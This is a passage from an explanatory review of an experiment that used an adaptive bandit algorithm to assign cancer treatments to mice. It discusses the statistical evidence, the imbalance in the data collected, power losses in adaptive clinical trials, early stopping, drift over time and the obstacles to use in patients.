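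The three mice in group D might all have been slow by chance. If half of all mice are slow, three in a row will be slow one time in eight. If the share is three in eight, as the fastest tumours suggest, the chance is about one in 19. A difference between medians is more likely to arise by chance, because it only requires at least two of the three mice in group D to be slow and at least three of the four on 5-FU to be fast. The chance of that is about one in six for either share of slow mice. These calculations assume that the drugs made no difference and that the mice were independent, but littermates might make runs of similar animals more common.

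The eight mice may also not be the right guide. They were transgenic and carried two genes from a human papillomavirus, but Durand and colleagues do not state which strain they used in 2018. A different strain could vary less or more.

In the box plots, each of the four groups lived longer than the one before. If the updates had no effect and nothing else changed over time, this order would occur by luck only about one time in 24. That is fairly good evidence of a trend, provided the box plots are more accurate than the records for individual mice. But the trend could have come from other changes in the laboratory rather than from the program's learning.

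Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a significance test on the animals' lifespans, though the researchers could have compared all ten adaptive mice with the four on 5-FU. A test would have been nearly pointless for the comparison they chose, which set the three mice in group D against those four. Even if every mouse in group D had outlived every mouse on 5-FU, a standard two-sided rank test would give p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A lower p-value would not have made up for the lack of random assignment either. According to *Reporting animal research*, the guide to the ARRIVE guidelines for animal studies, statistical inference is not valid unless animals are assigned to groups at random.

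Durand and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that the shrinking variation within groups needs checking in a larger cohort. The same caution applies to the gain in lifespan. For their survival experiments, Wiinberg and colleagues calculated beforehand how many animals they needed and randomly assigned seven to ten mice to each group. They chose transplanted tumours, which grow at similar times and rates, partly because tumours that arise in the animal's own skin would have required larger groups. The Cyprus tumours were of this second, more variable kind, and the largest comparison set had five mice.

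## What does adaptive allocation gain and cost, in animals and in patients?

Durand and Pineau wanted the adaptive phase to produce better data, especially on large tumours, and by that measure it did well. Durand and colleagues found that its last five mice (groups C and D) provided 59 records of tumours above 70 cubic millimetres, 40 per cent more than the 42 from the five mice in the random phase.

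The true gain could be larger or smaller than that. The random phase followed up to three tumours per mouse, while the program chose treatments by the main tumour alone. If the program's records also cover only main tumours, five tumours yielded more late-stage data than twelve had in the random phase. But the last five mice include group D, which lived longest, and the paper gives no matching count for groups A and B. The gain is also per animal. Staff measured the mice twice a week in both phases, so a mouse that lives longer provides more records but takes more weeks of work. A laboratory trying to use fewer animals would still benefit.

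### What the extra records cover

The adaptive phase collected very little data on two of the four treatments. Of its 261 records, 12 were for no treatment and 17 were for 5-FU alone, together 11 per cent. In the random phase, these two options made up 42 and 66 of the 163 records, together about two-thirds.

The gap matters most for large tumours. Groups C and D had only 11 records for 5-FU alone or no treatment at any tumour size, so at least 48 of the 59 late-stage records must be for imiquimod, with or without 5-FU. (The paper does not give this figure, but it follows from the paper's counts.) The new data therefore add almost nothing about how an advanced tumour responds to 5-FU alone or how fast it grows untreated.

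This happened because an algorithm that maximises reward collects information only to increase reward. Suppose a laboratory can collect 100 records on two treatments, and a single result has variance σ² under either treatment. If it splits the records evenly, the variance of the estimated difference is σ²(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.04σ². If it gives 90 to the treatment that looks better, the variance is σ²(1/90 + 1/10), or about 0.11σ². It would need 278 records at that split to match the precision of 100 split evenly.

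Durand describes a branch of bandit research, called pure exploration, that is closer to data collection. The learner gets a number of trials and is judged only on the quality of its final choice, not on its results during the trials. The mouse experiment doesn't fit well with either this version or the one that maximizes total reward. Poor treatments left it with fewer records, but a high total reward was not the real goal.

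How much the missing treatments matter depends on how the data will be used. A laboratory that only wants to choose the next treatment can ignore a clearly bad option. Durand and colleagues wanted to learn a sequence of treatments, but left that to future work. In a sequence, 5-FU alone might still be useful, for instance after a tumour stops responding to imiquimod. Untreated tumours also matter because their growth is the baseline for measuring any drug's effect.

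Because GP BESA is randomised, an analyst can partly correct for the imbalance. The paper plots the probability that the algorithm would assign each treatment at each tumour volume, separately for each group. A standard correction weights each record by one divided by that probability, so a record gets a weight of 2 if its treatment had a 50 per cent chance of being assigned, and 20 if it had a 5 per cent chance. This removes the bias, but a few heavily weighted records can dominate the result. With a deterministic algorithm such as CGP-UCB, many probabilities would be zero, and weighting could not make up for the missing records.

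### The cost in statistical power

In a clinical trial, uneven allocation makes it harder to prove that one treatment is better. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) measured this effect in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* by simulating a trial of 148 patients and two treatments, with success rates of 30 and 50 per cent. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each allocation rule. Power is the share of simulated trials that detected the difference.

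| Allocation rule | Patients on the better treatment | Average successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 65 | 80% |
| Highest estimate so far | 78% | 68 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70 | 36% |

The Gittins index is a score for each treatment that combines its results so far with the value of learning more about it. If two treatments have each succeeded half the time, the one with fewer patients gets the higher score. Each new patient receives the treatment with the highest score. Compared with equal randomisation, this rule produced 11 of a possible 15 extra successes, but it more than halved the statistical power because on average only 19 patients received the worse treatment.

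Villar and colleagues also found that these rules bias the estimates. If a treatment does badly by chance, the rule stops using it, so its average stays too low and the treatment looks worse than it is. The rule gives more patients a treatment that has done well by chance, and the extra results bring that treatment's average back towards the truth.

In the table, Thompson sampling produced six more successes with almost no loss of power. However, it gave false positives in 6.6 per cent of trials where the treatments were equally good, above the intended 5 per cent. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drawback in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*. For the same 20-point gap between treatments, they found that equal randomisation needs about 200 participants for 80 per cent power, while Thompson sampling can need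 around 2,000.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between versions of the algorithm. Villar and colleagues used one that starts with equal odds and never moves all the way to the usual Thompson sampling odds. A randomised rule can therefore lose a little statistical power or a great deal, depending on how strongly it favours the treatment that is ahead. Under GP BESA, 89 per cent of the adaptive records went to two of the four treatments, which suggests that it favours the leading treatments strongly.

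### When outcomes change over time

Adaptive allocation can also make two equally good treatments look different. Suppose the patients who join later are healthier, so that 40 per cent of the first 100 recover on either treatment, and 60 per cent of the next 100. The trial splits the first 100 evenly. Treatment A happens to look slightly better, so the algorithm gives it to 80 of the next 100.

Ignoring A's small early lead, 20 of A's first 50 patients recover, as do 48 of its next 80, or 52 per cent overall. For B, the figures are 20 of 50 and 12 of 20, or 46 per cent. The gap comes entirely from timing, because both treatments have a recovery rate of 40 per cent in the first period and 60 per cent in the second, when A has more patients. Equal allocation throughout would have given both treatments 50 per cent. Comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period also removes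 the gap, provided each period has enough patients on both treatments.

The mouse data are vulnerable to this problem. By the end of the experiment, about four in five of the records for 5-FU alone came from the random phase, while about four in five of those for imiquimod alone came from the adaptive phase. If tumours grew more slowly in the later years for some unrelated reason, imiquimod would have looked better than it was. The program would then have chosen it more often, worsening the imbalance.

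### Ways to reduce the cost

Villar and colleagues' remedy is to protect the control group. In a trial with four treatments, their controlled Gittins rule gives every fourth patient the control treatment and uses the Gittins index for the rest. They tested it on simulated trials of 423 patients in which one of three new treatments was better than the control. Equal randomisation put 25 per cent of patients on the best treatment and had 81 per cent power. The plain Gittins rule put 83 per cent of patients on the best treatment but had only 43 per cent power. The controlled rule did better than equal randomisation on both measures, with 64 per cent of patients on the best treatment and 93 per cent power.

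The rule works because the trial has to show that the best treatment beats the control, so only those two groups need to be large. It keeps them large by assigning fewer patients to the losing treatments. It doesn't help in a two-treatment trial, or when researchers want to know how the losing treatments compare. A steady supply of control patients also lets researchers check for changes over time.

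Li and colleagues address the false positives. Their method simulates the whole experiment many times, using the same algorithm but with every treatment equally good, and records how large a difference appears by chance. In a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated ones. In principle, this works with any bandit algorithm. But the simulations assume that each treatment's results follow the same distribution throughout, so the method does not protect against changes over time.

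They also propose a way to decide how much adaptation is worth having. Among designs that reach the required power, it picks the one with the highest score:

F = R/T − w log T

Here R is the total reward, T is the number of participants, and w is how much the experimenter minds making the experiment longer. Li and colleagues applied this to a simulation based on an online education experiment with six versions of a message about exam stress. With w at 0.01, equal randomisation needed 906 students and gave an average score of 81.0 out of 100. Thompson sampling needed 4,186 students and averaged 82.5. The best design, which used Thompson sampling 70 per cent of the time and equal randomisation otherwise, needed 1,338 students and averaged 81.9.

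In the formula, the cost of another participant does not depend on what earlier participants received. That does not fit the mouse study, where a better treatment also produced more records per animal. Some adaptation is therefore easier to justify in that study than in the exam experiment.

A laboratory can also save animals by stopping experiments early, without adapting which treatment each animal gets. In *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs*, Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2026) used the results of 2,738 published animal experiments to simulate what would have happened if researchers had checked the results two-thirds of the way through. In one design, an experiment stopped early if the result was already convincing, or if the predicted chance of a significant final result was below 10 per cent. The average experiment shrank from 22.5 animals to 17.6, saving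 about 13,500 animals in total. The share of experiments with a significant result fell from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent, though nobody knows how many of the lost findings were real.

Most of the saving came from stopping experiments that were unlikely to produce a result. Without that option, the same design saved only 1.4 animals per experiment. Early stopping suits a laboratory that wants to answer one question with as few animals as possible. It would not have given Durand and Pineau more records of large tumours, and animals assigned to the worse treatment would still have received it until the experiment stopped.

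### What separates the method from patients

Tumour volume was the only measurement the program used. An oncologist would also consider the type of tumour, its spread, and the patient's age and general health. Durand and colleagues called for experiments with more variables, and suggested combining BESA with neural networks or with Gaussian process methods built for many variables. More variables would require more data. Five variables with three levels each make 243 kinds of patient, so the 424 records from both phases would provide fewer than two per kind on average, even before they were divided between treatments. A good model shares information between similar patients, but it needs data to learn which patients are similar.

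The reward left out side effects. Another chapter of Durand's thesis, on bandits with several goals, describes a possible way to include them. The algorithm estimates how each option does on every goal, and an expert picks the preferred compromise. Durand and her colleagues tried this on a high-resolution microscope, where getting better images can fade the fluorescent dye more. An oncologist could weigh tumour control against toxicity in the same way, though Durand did not propose it for the cancer work. She warns that the options become hard to present to a person as the number of goals grows.

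Drug resistance is harder to handle because it depends on what the patient has already received. Durand and colleagues list past treatments as possible context for a contextual bandit, but did not include them in their experiment. Adding the previous drug to the context would let the program learn to alternate drugs, though holding one in reserve would still require full reinforcement learning.

A mouse's tumour shows some response within days, but a cancer patient's survival may take years to measure. Villar and colleagues point out that standard bandit rules need each result before the next patient joins, which limits them to outcomes that appear quickly or trials that recruit slowly. Doctors could use tumour shrinkage as an early signal, as the mouse experiment did, but a drug that shrinks tumours does not always prolong life.

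Cui and Papanicolaou (2026), in *Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation*, developed a bandit for this situation that uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard way to include patients whose outcome is still unknown. A patient who has been well for two years counts as evidence about those two years, and then drops out of the calculation. Like CGP-UCB, the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate. In simulated trials of 1,000 patients and three treatments, with survival rates of about 55, 47 and 45 per cent, it gave the best treatment to 642 patients on average, against 331 for equal randomisation.

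In 9 of 100 longer simulations, the original version never returned to the best treatment after the opening round. Aboutalebi and colleagues described a similar failure in BESA. Cui and Papanicolaou added a review step that can override the algorithm when the completed records suggest that another treatment may be better. With a suitable waiting period between reviews, this fixed all nine runs. The average reduction in regret across all 100 runs was less certain, at 14 with a standard error of 9.

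GP BESA also has no safety limit on exploration. It could leave a mouse with a large tumour untreated because it happened to draw an unusual sample of records, and Durand and colleagues proposed no safeguard. In patients, a committee would have to remove unacceptable options before the trial began, usually starting with "no treatment". Aboutalebi and colleagues' 2019 work on BESA partly addresses the safety problem by letting researchers penalise a treatment for erratic results as well as for a poor average. This makes the choice more cautious but does not limit the harm to any one patient.

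GP BESA has no proven limit on its regret, and Durand and colleagues asked for guarantees "under practically feasible assumptions". Cui and Papanicolaou proved that the regret of their corrected algorithm grows at most logarithmically, but their proof assumes, among other things, that patients drop out for reasons unrelated to their survival. This assumption often fails in practice because the sickest patients may leave. A bound on regret also does not control false positives, and Cui and Papanicolaou note that regulators want these controlled explicitly.

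### Replayed trials and live ones

Researchers have mostly tested bandits on human data by replaying finished trials. Yogatheesan Varatharajah and Brent Berry replayed the International Stroke Trial with a contextual bandit, in work first released in 2018 and published in 2022. Cui and Papanicolaou replayed a breast cancer trial that had compared two chemotherapy regimens, each given for four or six cycles. They put the patients in 500 random orders and let each algorithm choose treatments. Their original algorithm, without the review step, finished with a regret of 61, against 84 for equal randomisation.

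A replay is weaker evidence than it looks. Each patient in the original trial received only one treatment, so when the algorithm picks a different one, the outcome is unknown. Cui and Papanicolaou describe their protocol but do not explain how they handled this. Putting the patients in random order also removes any change over time, one of the main dangers in a live trial. A replay cannot show whether doctors would follow the recommendations or whether results would arrive quickly enough to be useful.

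Villar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no clinical trial had yet used the bandit solutions they reviewed. They quote the statistician Peter Armitage, who suggested in 1985 that the theorists were working on the wrong problem, that the people running trials were culpably unaware of the theory, or both. One practical objection is that deterministic rules are predictable, so a sponsor who works out which treatment comes next can choose which patient to enrol. GP BESA's random draw reduces this risk, but only when the treatments perform similarly.

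Some live cancer trials adapt how they assign treatments. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, gives patients a higher chance of receiving drugs that are doing well in tumours of the same type. Villar and colleagues note that its designers planned from the start to add new drugs. The trial's method is closer to Thompson sampling than to the mouse experiment, in which a program picked a new treatment for the same animal twice a week.

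Durand thinks field trials and theory depend on each other. She argues in her thesis that practical use tests algorithms outside the assumptions of their proofs, which exposes new constraints and problems for researchers to work on. In the mouse experiment, one such constraint was delayed feedback. Another chapter shows that theory can mislead, because her proof for a version of Thompson sampling required adding randomness to the algorithm's choices, but her experiments suggested this was unnecessary.

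The microscope algorithm also lacks proofs. She writes that researchers need to supply them in the medium term, so that people can understand the algorithms, improve them and be willing to adopt them. She expects this to be difficult if the assumptions have to be realistic.
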